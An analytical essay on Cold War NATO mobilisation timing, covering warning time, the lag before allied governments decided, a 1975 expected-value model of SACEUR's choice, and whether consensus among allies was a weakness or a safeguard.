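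A classified Pentagon study reached a similar result before the political upheaval in Eastern Europe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds*, the study found that NATO would have 33 to 44 days' warning in the most likely circumstances. The officials behind it considered two familiar scenarios out of date, an attack from a standing start and an attack after two weeks of mobilisation. Both had kept Western forces at high readiness over the previous decade.

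By April 1990 the Warsaw Pact was falling apart, which had probably lengthened NATO's warning time further while reducing its need for it. The National Intelligence Council thought Moscow could no longer rely on the East European armies and had to doubt whether it could move its own reinforcements through countries now openly hostile.

### Thirty days for the Pact and 23 for NATO

During the 1970s, American defence planners used a case in which the Pact mobilised for 30 days before attacking and NATO mobilised for 23. This case reflected the older expectation of a large, well-prepared offensive. Brown and colleagues also assumed 30 days of Pact mobilisation in their 1975 scenario.

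This left a seven-day mobilisation lag. If American intelligence needed one day to recognise the preparations, SACEUR and the governments had six days left.

The seven days look like a working assumption. NATO had never ordered a general mobilisation, so planners had no precedent for measuring the delay, and American officials did not always use the same figure. Lussier (1988), in the Congressional Budget Office study *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, assumed a lag of four days in her middle case and seven in her pessimistic case. She noted that the Defense Department had used the middle-case assumptions in earlier studies.

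The shorter the mobilisation, the more it matters whether the lag is four days or seven. The next table shows how many days NATO would have had to mobilise before the attack under each lag, for the 1978 preparation times and the 30-day planning case.

| Pact preparation | No lag | Four-day lag | Seven-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days (two fronts) | 4 | 0 | None; the attack comes 3 days before NATO's M-day |
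| 8 days (three fronts) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 days (five fronts) | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| 30 days (planning case) | 30 | 26 | 23 |

In the 30-day planning case, a week's delay uses up less than a quarter of NATO's time. Against a three-front attack, which most of the agencies considered more likely than a two-front one, the same delay leaves only one day. A planner who tested NATO's forces only in the 30-day case could therefore conclude that a delayed political decision was a minor problem.

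This calculation may overstate the delay, because it assumes the same lag however urgent the danger. Ministers who saw 50 divisions preparing at full speed might decide faster than ministers who watched a crisis grow over a month. The slower crisis would also produce earlier warnings, and ministers could act on those before the Pact's formal M-day. But a faster decision is not guaranteed in either case, because ministers would have less time to settle disagreements in a sudden attack and weaker evidence in a slow crisis.

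### The argument about a standing start

Some critics thought NATO would get far less than 23 days' warning of a Pact attack. In 1976 the Belgian general Robert Close described a surprise attack that could reach the Rhine in 48 hours. In 1977 Senators Sam Nunn and Dewey Bartlett cautioned that the Pact could attack with only a few days' warning. Congressman Les Aspin and others replied that an attack small enough to surprise NATO would be too weak to succeed.

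In 1978 the CIA and the other intelligence agencies agreed with Aspin about the extreme case. They thought that 10 to 15 Soviet divisions near the border could attack in just under 24 hours and might win some early victories. The divisions would then be in difficulty, with no front-level headquarters to direct them and incomplete supply lines. NATO would start to mobilise at almost the same time as the Pact, and the rest of the Soviet forces would be unprepared if the war became nuclear. The agencies saw "virtually no chance" that Moscow would take such a risk.

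They took the same view of a small attack with a limited aim, such as seizing West Berlin or Hamburg, because it would give up the advantage of surprise and leave NATO free to mobilise its much greater industrial resources and manpower.

By 1984 the CIA was even more doubtful. It thought only a few divisions might be able to attack within 24 hours, and that the attempt could easily end in chaos. Pact divisions in East Germany and Czechoslovakia were not at full strength in peacetime, and units usually took days, weeks or even months to prepare for a large scheduled exercise. A second day's notice would improve their chances only slightly. This counts heavily against Close, whose 48-hour advance depended on a large force that could move at once and keep itself supplied.

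Nunn and Bartlett had the stronger case. The agencies expected a few days' warning before a two-front attack, and some 40 divisions were far more than a raiding force. They thought the Pact would attack that way only in extraordinarily urgent circumstances, but they did not rule it out. With a seven-day lag, the attack would have begun before NATO mobilised. Aspin's argument dealt well with divisions driving straight out of their barracks, but it was less reassuring about a hurried attack by forces that had taken four days to prepare.

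The two dangers also called for different remedies. In a standing start, American intelligence would probably see troops moving within hours, but analysts might still be arguing over what the movement meant when the fighting began. A faster Council could do little about that, so NATO would depend on the troops already in position and on whatever authority governments had given SACEUR for States Orange and Scarlet. Before a two-front attack, governments would have about three days, which was enough for a decision if they were ready to make one.

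### How long the reinforcements needed

In the late 1970s the United States set a goal of having ten divisions in Europe within ten days of a decision to reinforce. It already had about four in Germany, so another six would have to cross the Atlantic. Equipment stored in Europe made this conceivable, since shipping tanks and artillery would have taken much longer.

Warsaw Pact planners seem to have believed that the United States could reinforce Europe quickly. The CIA reported in 1984 that they expected six more US divisions and 60 squadrons of combat aircraft to arrive within ten days, and NATO to increase its forces in Europe by about 50 divisions and 900 aircraft within 30 days. A secret Soviet assessment, which the CIA described in 1978, estimated that NATO troops already in Germany would need only six hours to send their covering units forward and one and a half to two days to deploy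 the first of their main ground units for combat.

These are Soviet assumptions, and the CIA called the Soviet view of NATO conservative, meaning that Soviet planners preferred to overrate their enemy. NATO might have performed worse in practice. The assumptions still had some deterrent value, because a Soviet leader who expected six American divisions to arrive in ten days had a reason not to start a war that would last longer than that.

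The REFORGER exercises could not show how long the whole process of reinforcement would take in a crisis. Their dates were agreed in advance, so the troops set off without waiting for governments to debate whether the danger was real.

Several of the steps needed political approval, but not always from the same authority. The US government could order its divisions to leave the United States, and each European government decided when to call up its own reservists. The Council had to approve the formal alerts, which would set the allies moving together. The measures that SACEUR could order himself would not bring a Dutch battalion up to strength or move an American division across the ocean.

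The steps also depended on one another. American troops might land on time but still need ports, airfields and railways in countries that had not yet mobilised. A division that reached its storage depot on the tenth day would still have to check its vehicles, load ammunition and drive to its sector before it was ready to fight.

The Americans aimed to finish reinforcing in ten days, so a three-day difference in NATO's lag could matter. If the Pact took 14 days to prepare five fronts and NATO's lag was four days, the Americans would have the ten days they needed. With a lag of seven days, the attack would come three days before they were due to finish. If the Pact took 30 days to prepare, the same seven-day lag would leave 23 days, and the Americans would finish with almost two weeks to spare. But 23 days would still not be enough for NATO's whole increase of 50 divisions, for which Pact planners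 allowed 30 days.

### What a lost day cost

Lussier made the clearest published attempt to measure the effect of delay on military strength. She scored each type of weapon for its quality and its importance in ground combat, added up the scores in every unit, and expressed each unit's total as a share of an American armoured division's. She then divided the Pact's total by NATO's to get a force ratio, so a ratio of two meant that the Pact had twice NATO's combat strength. She calculated this ratio for 90 days after the Pact mobilised, under three sets of assumptions.

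| | Favourable to NATO | Middle | Unfavourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's mobilisation lag | None | 4 days | 7 days |
| France | Mobilises and fights | Mobilises | Does not mobilise |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia | Do not mobilise | Mobilise | Take part |
| Least prepared Soviet divisions ready | After up to 90 days | Within 60 days | After 25 days |
| Pact-to-NATO force ratio | Never above 1.3 | Between 1.5 and 1.7 after the first 15 days | Above 3.7 on day 2; always above 1.7 |

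Most experts thought NATO could hold out against a force ratio of between 1.2 and 2.0 across the whole region. By that standard, NATO looks strong in the favourable case and might achieve a stalemate in the middle one, but its prospects look bleak in the unfavourable one.

Lussier changed other assumptions along with the lag, so the three extra days cannot explain all of the difference between the two cases. The highest ratio occurs two days after the Pact mobilises, before NATO would have started to mobilise even with a four-day lag. Any gap between the two cases on that day must therefore come from the other changes, which are France's absence and the faster readiness of the weakest Soviet divisions.

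A simple formula separates the effect of delay from the rest:

force ratio on day *t* = Pact strength on day *t* ÷ NATO strength after (*t* − lag) days of mobilisation

In an invented example, NATO begins with 30 units of strength and adds 1.5 a day for 20 days once it mobilises, while the Pact has 60 units on day 10. If NATO mobilises at once, it has 45 units on day 10, and the Pact-to-NATO ratio is 1.33. A four-day delay leaves NATO with 39 units and a ratio of 1.54, and a seven-day delay leaves it with 34.5 units and a ratio of 1.74. Each day of delay between the fourth and the seventh therefore adds an average of about 0.07 to the ratio.

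By day 40 NATO has finished mobilising in all three cases, and the earlier delay no longer affects the ratio. A lost day therefore matters most while reinforcements are arriving quickly and hardly matters once they have arrived, provided that NATO has survived until then. This is another reason delay looks much less serious in a long mobilisation than in a short one.

Lussier also examined ways to reduce the ratio, always starting from her middle case. One was building barriers along the border between the two German states, such as steep wooded slopes or buried pipes full of explosives that would blow open ditches in wartime. These would slow the attackers while NATO got into position. She estimated that they might reduce the ratio by 20 per cent on day 10 and would cost between $700 million and $5 billion. An additional American division would cost about $41 billion by 2008 and reduce the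 ratio by 2 per cent on day 60.

The two results are for different days, so the comparison is not a fair one, but they suggest that gaining time could cost less than adding troops. The barriers had political drawbacks, since they would damage the landscape and emphasise the division of Germany.

Lussier noted that her ratios leave out training, morale, leadership and losses once the fighting starts. They also leave out aircraft and support units, in which NATO invested heavily, so they may make NATO look weaker than it was. She used a second model, by Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, to simulate the loss of troops and territory and include the contribution of aircraft. This model needed further assumptions about how a battle would develop, and it could not measure leadership or morale either.

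There are also historical reasons for caution about force ratios. In 1940 Germany defeated France and its allies in six weeks without having more men or tanks than they did, so a count of weapons beforehand would have been little help in predicting the result. NATO and the Pact never fought a war against which the models could be checked, and a minister could not tell from a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.7 whether one more day of discussion would lose a battle.

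The average for the whole region also doesn't show where delay would do the most harm. Lussier found that even under her middle assumptions the ratio could exceed three in some northern areas, where several allies had fewer or less capable weapons than the Americans. Many defence experts thought an attacker needed a local advantage of three or four to one to break through. The Dutch corps, which had to call up reservists and travel from the Netherlands, was to defend part of that northern front. A late decision in The Hague could leave a gap there even if the Americans arrived on time farther south.

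## How long would the decision itself take?

American planners who put NATO's mobilisation four or seven days behind the Warsaw Pact's mostly assumed the delay. Brown and colleagues tried to estimate it with their 1975 scenario of a 30-day Pact mobilisation. They concluded that NATO would declare a Reinforced Alert, which they treated as mobilisation, on about day 15. SACEUR would recommend the alert after a week and the governments would approve it about eight days later, so NATO would have half as long to mobilise as the Pact.

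This was roughly twice the seven-day delay in the official planning case. The paper presented its figure as illustrative and certainly not definitive. It described the method as more useful than the number, because a planner could change any assumption and see how the date changed.

### SACEUR's daily choice

For the first part of the delay, they modelled how a rational SACEUR would decide. On each day of an imagined crisis, he could mobilise or wait. He would choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

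The crisis ran from 1 February, four days before the Pact's M-day, to an attack on 7 March. East-West relations had been steadily worsening, and Soviet naval activity was increasing in the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean. Six experienced intelligence analysts acted as SACEUR's intelligence staff and received new reports for each day. They estimated how likely the Pact was to attack, how long it had been mobilising and how many days remained. In the combined and smoothed estimates, the probability of attack rose from 11 per cent on 1 February to 98 per cent on the day before the attack.

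A defence specialist predicted how much later NATO would mobilise if it did not do so on a given day. Senior officers with command experience supplied the values.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| No attack, and NATO does not mobilise (status quo) | 1,000 |
| No attack, but NATO mobilises (false alarm) | 995 |
| Attack after 30 days, with NATO also mobilised for 30 days (full readiness) | 100 |
| Attack after 30 days, with NATO not mobilised at all (surprise) | 0 |

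The scale is arbitrary, and only the distances between outcomes matter. The officers thought a war with NATO fully ready would still be far closer to a surprise attack than to peace, so they gave it 100. They valued avoiding a false alarm at five units, a twentieth of the value of full readiness.

Five units is a very small penalty for mobilising several countries by mistake. The paper argued that if NATO mobilised during a period of tension and no attack followed, people would credit NATO with deterring one, whether or not the Pact had planned to attack. It admitted that this value was controversial. Another SACEUR might believe that one or two false alarms would leave NATO with no political future.

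The model also greatly simplified the choice. A complete version would have required millions of estimates to cover every report SACEUR might receive on later days and every move that might follow. The model instead used a single best guess for each timing, which its authors thought was good enough but had not verified.

### Two days worked through

On day 0, the Pact's M-day, the analysts put the probability of attack at 19 per cent. They thought the Pact had already been mobilising for nine days, when in the script it had only just begun, and they expected the attack in 25 days instead of 30. If NATO mobilised at once and the attack came, it would have 25 days to prepare, which was worth 89.9 on the officers' scale. If it waited, the defence specialist expected it to mobilise 6.9 days later, which would leave about 18 days, worth 77.6. The model also included a 5 per cent chance that NATO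 would mobilise later even if no attack was coming.

Mobilise today: 0.19 × 89.9 + 0.81 × 995 = 823.0

Wait: 0.19 × 77.6 + 0.81 × (0.05 × 995 + 0.95 × 1,000) = 824.5

Waiting was better by 1.5 units. By day 7 the analysts put the chance of an attack at 53 per cent. They also expected it sooner, so NATO could achieve less by mobilising. Mobilising that day was worth 78.2 if the attack came, and waiting was worth 73.8.

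Mobilise today: 0.53 × 78.2 + 0.47 × 995 = 509.1

Wait: 0.53 × 73.8 + 0.47 × (0.05 × 995 + 0.95 × 1,000) = 509.0

Both totals are much lower than on day 0 because war had become more likely whatever NATO did. Day 7 was the first day on which mobilising had the higher total, by about a tenth of a unit, so Brown and colleagues took a week as SACEUR's lag.

They did not give a formula for the point at which he should change his mind, but one follows from their numbers. Let *p* be the probability of attack. *G* is the gain from mobilising now instead of later if the attack comes. *C* is the expected cost of a false alarm if it does not. SACEUR should mobilise when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the threshold is:

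*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *G*)

A false alarm does five units of harm, but NATO has a 5 per cent chance of suffering that harm later even if it waits. *C* is therefore 5 × 0.95 = 4.75.

| | Day 0 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from mobilising now (*G*) | 89.9 − 77.6 = 12.3 | 78.2 − 73.8 = 4.4 |
| Expected cost of a false alarm (*C*) | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Threshold (*p*\*) | 28% | 52% |
| Analysts' probability of attack | 19% | 53% |

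The threshold nearly doubled in a week, so SACEUR needed much stronger evidence on day 7 than on day 0, even though the attack was closer. The threshold rose because the specialist expected NATO to mobilise soon anyway. He predicted a shorter wait as the attack approached, so SACEUR gained less by acting immediately.

In the model, SACEUR is willing to wait because he is confident that he will get another chance to mobilise. If he thought instead that NATO would mobilise today or never, the gain on day 0 would be the full 89.9 units, the loss from a false alarm would be 5, and the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. The analysts had put the probability at 11 per cent four days earlier, so he would have wanted to mobilise before the Pact did.

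### How firm is the first week?

Small changes in the values would change the date considerably. If the officers had rated a false alarm at three units instead of five, mobilising would have been the better choice on day 0. If they had rated it at 5.3, waiting would still have been better on day 7. The authors recognised that the result was critically sensitive to this judgement, and no experiment could establish whether three or five was right.

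A larger problem is that the model leaves out the main reason for caution, which is that an alert might start a war. It also ignores the chance that an alert might prevent one, because it gives the same probability of attack whether or not NATO mobilises. The difference between peace and war, about 900 units, therefore cancels out of the choice, and SACEUR compares only the five units lost in a false alarm with a few units gained from extra readiness.

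Even a tiny effect on the chance of war would outweigh everything else in the calculation. On day 0, mobilising would have been the better choice if it had cut the probability of attack by about 0.2 percentage points. On day 7, it would have been the worse choice if it had raised that probability by about 0.01 percentage points. The allies had argued over this effect in the Berlin debates of 1962, and neither side could have measured it to within even one percentage point.

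Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario left out any influence NATO might have on the Pact. They thought a SACEUR who believed Soviet leaders could still change their minds might recommend mobilisation three or four days sooner, partly to find out whether the Pact was preparing an attack or an exercise. He might even welcome a false alarm, believing he had persuaded the Soviets to pursue their aims by other means.

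In the model, SACEUR's recommendation also takes effect at once. The paper notes that he might recommend mobilisation earlier if he expected the Council to take time. For NATO to mobilise on day 7 with an eight-day Council lag, he would have had to ask the day before the Pact began to mobilise. He would have been asking 15 governments to prepare for war while analysts on his own staff still thought an attack unlikely.

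The one-week estimate has some independent support. Military sources who were asked directly when SACEUR would act gave answers in the same range as the model. They thought a recommendation before day 3 or 4 extremely doubtful and one by day 9 almost certain. However, people with similar careers had supplied the model's values, so the agreement may reflect these officers' shared outlook more than how SACEUR would have behaved.

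### The governments' eight or ten days

The authors did not model the second part of the delay, the Council lag, which was the longest and least certain part of their estimate. They wrote that NATO could not be treated as a single rational decision-maker, and relied instead on informal military judgements about how the Council's members would behave, the weakest method in the estimate. They drew partly on the work of Graham Allison, a political scientist who explained government decisions in the Cuban missile crisis through bureaucratic routines.

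In their account of the Council, NATO reaches Military Vigilance between about day 3 and day 5, and SACEUR recommends a Simple Alert about 48 hours later. Governments' own intelligence services begin to report activity in East Germany and a call-up of Soviet reservists. Soviet authorities then arrest American and British embassy staff in Moscow, and the signs of attack become more explicit between days 8 and 11. After day 10, some of the countries nearest the danger start civil and military preparations, and by day 13 they have begun many Reinforced Alert measures.

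On day 15 the governments learn that Soviet divisions are moving into the forward area. The authors thought this would almost certainly lead to the equivalent of a Reinforced Alert within a day or two. That puts the decision at about day 17, ten days after SACEUR's recommendation.

Their summary gives eight days rather than ten. That figure appears to come from a version of the scenario in which reports could arrive earlier or later than scripted, and it fits their view that governments would have most of the essential intelligence by day 15. In a third version, based on a consensus among the analysts and other military personnel, SACEUR makes his recommendation between days 5 and 10, and the governments approve it between days 15 and 20.

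| Version | Approval | Days left before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, with a Council lag of about 8 days | Day 15 | 15 |
| Fixed script, with a Council lag of about 10 days | Day 17 | 13 |
| Consensus of analysts and military personnel | Days 15 to 20 | 10 to 15 |
| Full range, allowing for uncertain intelligence | Days 9 to 21 | 9 to 21 |

The range in the last row matters more than the difference between eight and ten days. NATO might have had as little as nine days to prepare or as much as three weeks. A planner who used only the central figure would have hidden a disagreement large enough to determine whether American reinforcements arrived in time.

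Governments were expected to decide more slowly than SACEUR for several reasons. He would recognise an accelerated Pact mobilisation more readily and draw better conclusions from poor or ambiguous evidence. Ministers would also have to answer at home for the later stages of alert, which would disrupt rail and barge traffic and affect the use of fuel reserves. An unstable government might be especially reluctant. Governments also had good reason to hesitate before full mobilisation, because NATO could not easily retreat from it unless the Pact made a significant concession. Some military experts thought full mobilisation would mean a third world war and that Washington would make the real decision.

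In the script, however, the governments seem to spend most of the time waiting for better evidence. They agree within a day or two of the news about the Soviet divisions. Better communications between Brussels and the capitals would have done little to shorten that wait. It might have been shorter if intelligence had arrived earlier, or if governments had been willing to act on supply activity before troops moved.

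### Was the decision slower than the warning?

On the 1975 estimates, NATO would have reached a decision before an attack that followed a 30-day mobilisation, although it is often claimed that deciding would have taken longer than the warning allowed. The first firm signs would have appeared at about the Pact's M-day, giving NATO 30 days of warning, and the decision would have taken about 15. Even if approval had come on day 21, the latest date in the estimated range, NATO would have had nine days left.

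The paper added that some countries might not have fully committed themselves to formal mobilisation when the attack began. For those countries the claim could have been true. But according to the paper, partial mobilisation and SACEUR's own measures would still have brought most of the major countries' forces to an advanced stage of readiness.

The claim looks stronger for shorter mobilisations. If the Pact needed only ten days and NATO still took 15, the attack would come five days before the governments approved the alert. But Brown and colleagues did not run a ten-day case. They listed it with five-day and 20-day cases as possible further work, and said the Joint Chiefs' staff could run them with little technical help.

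The lag would not necessarily be 15 days in a faster crisis, because the Council in the script is responding to events. If the Pact mobilised in ten days, its divisions would have to move sooner, and the governments would hear about it sooner. The next table shows what happens if the lag stays at 15 days or shrinks in proportion to the Pact's preparations. The eight-day and 14-day cases are the CIA's 1978 estimates for attacks with three and five fronts.

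| Pact preparation | Days left if the lag stays at 15 | Days left if the lag shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 15 |
| 14 days | None; attack comes 1 day before approval | 7 |
| 10 days | None; attack comes 5 days before approval | 5 |
| 8 days | None; attack comes 7 days before approval | 4 |

The answer probably lay between the two columns. The authors expected SACEUR's early alert measures to prepare governments for the decision over about a week, and an eight-day crisis would hardly leave time for that.

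Simon (1988) makes a careful version of the claim in *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Mobilization*, a volume from the National Defense University, a Pentagon college. He argues that, with NATO's growing reliance on reservists, the military would probably need a decision before politicians could make one, even at the earliest. Because preparation also takes time, this holds whenever decision time and preparation time together exceed warning time.

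By that test, the 30-day case gives a mixed result. Fifteen days for the decision and ten for six American divisions to cross the Atlantic come to 25, which is within the warning. The larger NATO build-up that Pact planners feared would have taken 30 days after the decision, or 45 in all, which is too long, and even an immediate decision would have left no time to spare. Karl Lowe, writing in the same volume, doubted that the United States could meet its ten-day goal until it made up known shortages, so the 25-day total may be too low.

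### What the 30-day script left out

In the 1975 scenario, the Pact makes no feints and attempts no deception. The script also omits the irrelevant and conflicting reports that analysts would really have received, on the grounds that these would complicate their work without materially changing their estimates. That seems optimistic, because the model's date depends on the probability passing 50 per cent in the second week, and false or confusing reports could have kept it lower for longer.

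A Soviet planner might also have avoided a conspicuous 30-day mobilisation. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, Paul Davis (1988), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described the scenario that worried him most. The Soviets would gradually raise the readiness of their weaker divisions over many months, then mobilise briefly and attack. Meanwhile, Moscow would hint that war was still avoidable if NATO did nothing provocative, such as mobilising fully.

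The plan's slow build-up would give analysts time to get used to each new level of activity, which would hold down their estimate of the probability of an attack. The hints would make mobilisation seem more dangerous, so governments would demand a higher probability before they agreed to it. Davis did not assume the plan would succeed, because a vigilant NATO could use the same months to build obstacles, adjust its plans and raise its everyday readiness. But he was unsure that political leaders would do so if the signals were ambiguous and other events distracted them.

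The 1975 estimate also measures only the date of the Reinforced Alert, so it may not reflect smaller steps taken earlier. According to Simons (1980), in *NATO's Interacting Models of National Mobilization*, countries differed in how much their governments could do before the alert. Parliaments on the continent had authorised defence ministers to recall specified numbers of army reservists early in a crisis. Belgium, West Germany and the Netherlands could fill important posts this way without the publicity of a full call-up.

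The United States, Britain and Canada had made no such formal arrangement for their armies. The US President could call up a limited number of selected reservists without declaring a national emergency, but that limit covered the navy and air force as well as the army. Britain's defence secretary had wider powers in theory. By 1980 he could call up any number of reservists in an emergency, as long as he told Parliament immediately.

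An early start by the Americans could also have caused problems in Europe, because the reservists meant to handle military cargo there would still have been at their civilian jobs. Simons also cites press reports on the American mobilisation exercise Nifty Nugget, which indicated that heavy use of the military airlift fleet would probably cause bottlenecks. Partial measures would therefore have helped the armies already on the continent more than reinforcements from across the Atlantic.

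Simons notes that each country also had its own procedure for formal mobilisation. On the continent, a decision by the full cabinet was generally enough, but West Germany's parliament first had to declare a national emergency. In the United States, Congress had to declare or affirm one. His paper does not cover how long these decisions might take. The 1975 figure of eight days for the Council lag is not broken down into national steps, so it is unclear how much parliamentary business it would cover.

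The estimates seem to have come from Americans. Brown and colleagues suggested showing the script and the model to selected foreign nationals, to learn how they would read the evidence and how much they feared a premature mobilisation. The researchers expected longer talks with SHAPE staff and representatives of the major allies to improve the estimate most. This was good advice, because the Council lag depended on the views of cabinets in Bonn, The Hague and elsewhere, which American officers could only guess at.

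### Other judgements of the delay

American force planning assumed lags of four and seven days, compared with the 15 days estimated in 1975. The 1975 study allowed seven days for SACEUR's recommendation alone. If that was right, even the seven-day lag left the governments no time to decide. The planners may have expected earlier intelligence or a quicker recommendation from SACEUR, but seven days for the whole process was optimistic compared with the only study that tried to estimate the delay step by step.

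Other specialists of the 1980s doubted that a single figure was useful. Davis criticised the standard planning case, which assumed that the United States and all its allies would mobilise together and carry out their plans smoothly. He thought this was probably too optimistic for independent nations reacting to an ambiguous warning. He varied many assumptions in simulated wars, including how quickly each ally acted, instead of offering another best estimate.

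He found that small changes could reverse the outcome. In one kind of case, NATO held at or near the border, but its defence quickly collapsed when he assumed that one ally had mobilised more slowly than the others or that American reinforcements had arrived late. His published charts were only illustrations, so they do not show how many days of delay it took to cause the collapse. They suggest that a single figure of 15 days could be misleading, because one very late ally might matter more than the average delay.

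Neither the planners nor Davis tried to explain why political leaders might ignore a warning for weeks. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) examines that question. According to its publisher, the Brookings Institution, Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941, but he believed he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might seem provocative.

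This kind of disbelief has no typical length. In the 1975 model's terms, Stalin thought mobilising would raise the probability of attack, so more evidence of German preparations would not necessarily have persuaded him to mobilise. For such a leader, the delay lasts until the attack. The 1975 study could not produce this result because it assumed that NATO's actions had no effect on the Pact and that governments would agree soon after the evidence became strong.

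NATO's growing dependence on reservists may have changed the delay after 1975, but it is hard to say whether it made the delay longer or shorter. Simon calculated that the alliance's active forces shrank by 27 per cent between 1960 and 1985. Calling up reservists disrupts the economy and people's lives, so he thought relying on them made decisions more painful and harder to carry out. But an army that depends on reservists also gains more from mobilising in time. If the harm from a false alarm and the gain from acting both doubled, the threshold in the 1975 model would stay the same. Governments might still have hesitated longer, because voters would feel the disruption at once and see the benefit only if war came.

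The Soviet Union had found another way to save time. Ryszard Kuklinski, a colonel on the Polish General Staff and one of Simon's sources, later said in an interview that Poland had signed a secret statute in 1979 or 1980 that put its forces under direct Soviet command in a crisis or war. Moscow could then have sent orders to Polish armies without consulting Poland's leaders. Romania appears to have refused a similar arrangement. Its president, Nicolae Ceausescu, said publicly after a Pact meeting in November 1978 that only Romania's own institutions could send its army into action.

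## Why does agreement among all take longer than a decision by one, and is that a fault?

If Kuklinski's account is right, Moscow could have sent the Polish army to war with a single decision. NATO could begin a Reinforced Alert only when every government had agreed. Fourteen governments that were ready on Monday might still be waiting for the fifteenth on Friday, though they could prepare their own forces in the meantime.

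### Waiting for the last government

Governments could read the same evidence and still disagree, because some feared a false alarm more than others. The threshold formula from the 1975 model gives an idea of how much this would matter. On day 7 of the script, Brown and colleagues put the gain from mobilising immediately at 4.4 units and the harm of a false alarm at 5. The table below changes only the harm, using invented values of 3, 10 and 20 for illustration.

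| Harm of a false alarm | Probability of attack needed on day 7 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 (the 1975 value) | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 81% |

The analysts put the probability of attack at 53 per cent that day. Allies in the first two rows would have agreed to mobilise and those in the last two would have refused, and none of them would have made a mistake. Because NATO decides by consensus, it could not mobilise until the evidence met the highest threshold of any ally, 81 per cent, however convinced the others became.

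For later research, Brown and colleagues suggested running their model separately for the major allies to find the outer limits of when each would call for mobilisation.

Consensus would take time even if every government had the same threshold, because some would finish deliberating later than others. Suppose that each of 15 governments takes three days on average to decide, independently of the others. Suppose also that their decision times follow an exponential distribution, so an undecided government is equally likely to decide in the next hour however long it has already spent. Most governments then decide fairly quickly, and a few take much longer.

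With all 15 undecided, the first answer arrives after an average of 3 ÷ 15 days, or about five hours. The second takes another 3 ÷ 14 days. The gaps grow as fewer governments remain, and the last one takes three more days by itself. For *n* governments, the total is:

average time until all agree = 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

| Agreement needed from | 15 governments | 32 governments |
|---|---|---|
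| A majority | 2.2 days | 2.2 days |
| All but one | 7.0 days | 9.2 days |
| All | 10.0 days | 12.2 days |

The typical government takes three days to decide, but the alliance takes ten. Growing from 15 members to 32, NATO's size since 2024, adds only about two days. One very slow member adds more, since the alliance's average rises to about 14 days if one of the 15 governments averages ten days instead of three.

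The ten-day result matches the longer of the 1975 estimates for the Council lag only by coincidence, because the three-day average is invented.

### Allies that watched one another

Real governments would not have decided independently. Brown and colleagues expected West Germany, France, the Benelux countries and Britain to respond in roughly that order, and noted that some countries would influence others. A Dutch cabinet that saw West Germany calling up reservists and American troops boarding aircraft would have had good reason to follow. Allies also received some of the same news at the same time, such as the report in the 1975 script that Soviet divisions were moving forward.

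If every government copied one leader, the average in the illustration would fall from ten days to the leader's three. If that leader were Washington, the arrangement would work well when Washington was sure of the danger, but the others would hesitate whenever it did. The average would then be a poor guide to how long NATO would take in a particular crisis. Allies that relied on American intelligence would also share any mistakes in it.

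### Reasons to hesitate

A government that fears provoking an attack could refuse an alert almost regardless of the evidence, because on the 1975 scale even a slight rise in the chance of war outweighs the extra readiness.

Economic disruption also raised the threshold for an alert, because it made a false alarm more expensive. The burden was heavier for countries whose armies were made up mostly of reservists, since an alert took more people from their jobs, and for countries that carried the alliance's supplies, since they lost more of their commercial rail and barge traffic.

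Weak governments also had to consider the political consequences. In a coalition, several parties might each be able to bring down the cabinet, so the cabinet needed a consensus of its own. If each of the 15 governments in the illustration were a coalition of two parties, and each party took three days on average, NATO would wait about 12 days for the slowest of the 30 parties.

Parliamentary procedure could delay even a willing government. In West Germany, parliament had to declare an emergency before formal mobilisation, which would take time without changing any minister's view of the danger. This delay is the easiest to reduce in advance, because a parliament can pass the necessary laws in peacetime.

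Allies also had unequal intelligence, which affected how likely each thought an attack was. A small ally with few sources of its own had to take a larger ally's word for much of the evidence, and it might reasonably discount what it could not check. Its estimate would then lag behind Washington's, so it would agree later even if it feared a false alarm no more than the Americans did.

Governments also knew that standing down would be hard without a concession from the Pact. A minister who agreed on day 7 was therefore accepting weeks of disruption, with no obvious end if neither an attack nor a concession came. Governments would have needed less evidence to approve measures they could easily cancel.

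### A weakness or a safeguard?

Betts applied his argument about political disbelief to the defence of Western Europe. He found missed opportunities to react before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. It seemed to him that Moscow had protected itself by keeping more forces than it needed. Without such a surplus, he argued, it was vital that existing forces could fight when needed. NATO would get little use from a division kept in its barracks because ministers were still debating.

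However, these cases do not show that consensus causes the problem, because a single leader or government is also slow to decide when it does not believe the warning. Stalin needed nobody's agreement in 1941, and the United States before Pearl Harbor was a single government.

Consensus makes it more likely that a government that disbelieves a warning will have a say in the decision. Suppose each government has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a true warning, independently of the others. A single decision-maker would then fail to act on one true warning in ten. Among 15 governments, the chance that at least one rejects the warning is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent, and among 32 it is 97 per cent.

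The unanimity rule also protects against false warnings. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of believing a false warning, a single decision-maker would mobilise by mistake in one of every ten false warnings, but 15 independent governments would almost never all make the same mistake. In practice the protection was much weaker, because the allies shared intelligence and followed Washington's lead. This helped them agree quickly, but it also made them more likely to make the same error.

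People who valued the check worried that one side's mobilisation would prompt the other's. The usual example is the summer of 1914. Russia mobilised, Germany's war plan required an attack before Russia was ready, and within days a crisis in the Balkans had become a European war. Historians still disagree about how far the mobilisation timetables forced leaders into war and how far they had already accepted it.

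The comparison with NATO is imperfect because German mobilisation in 1914 led straight into an invasion, whereas NATO's plans were for defence. The danger for NATO was the Soviet reaction, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Pact might attack to forestall a NATO mobilisation. If it might, a rule that let any one government stop the process had some value.

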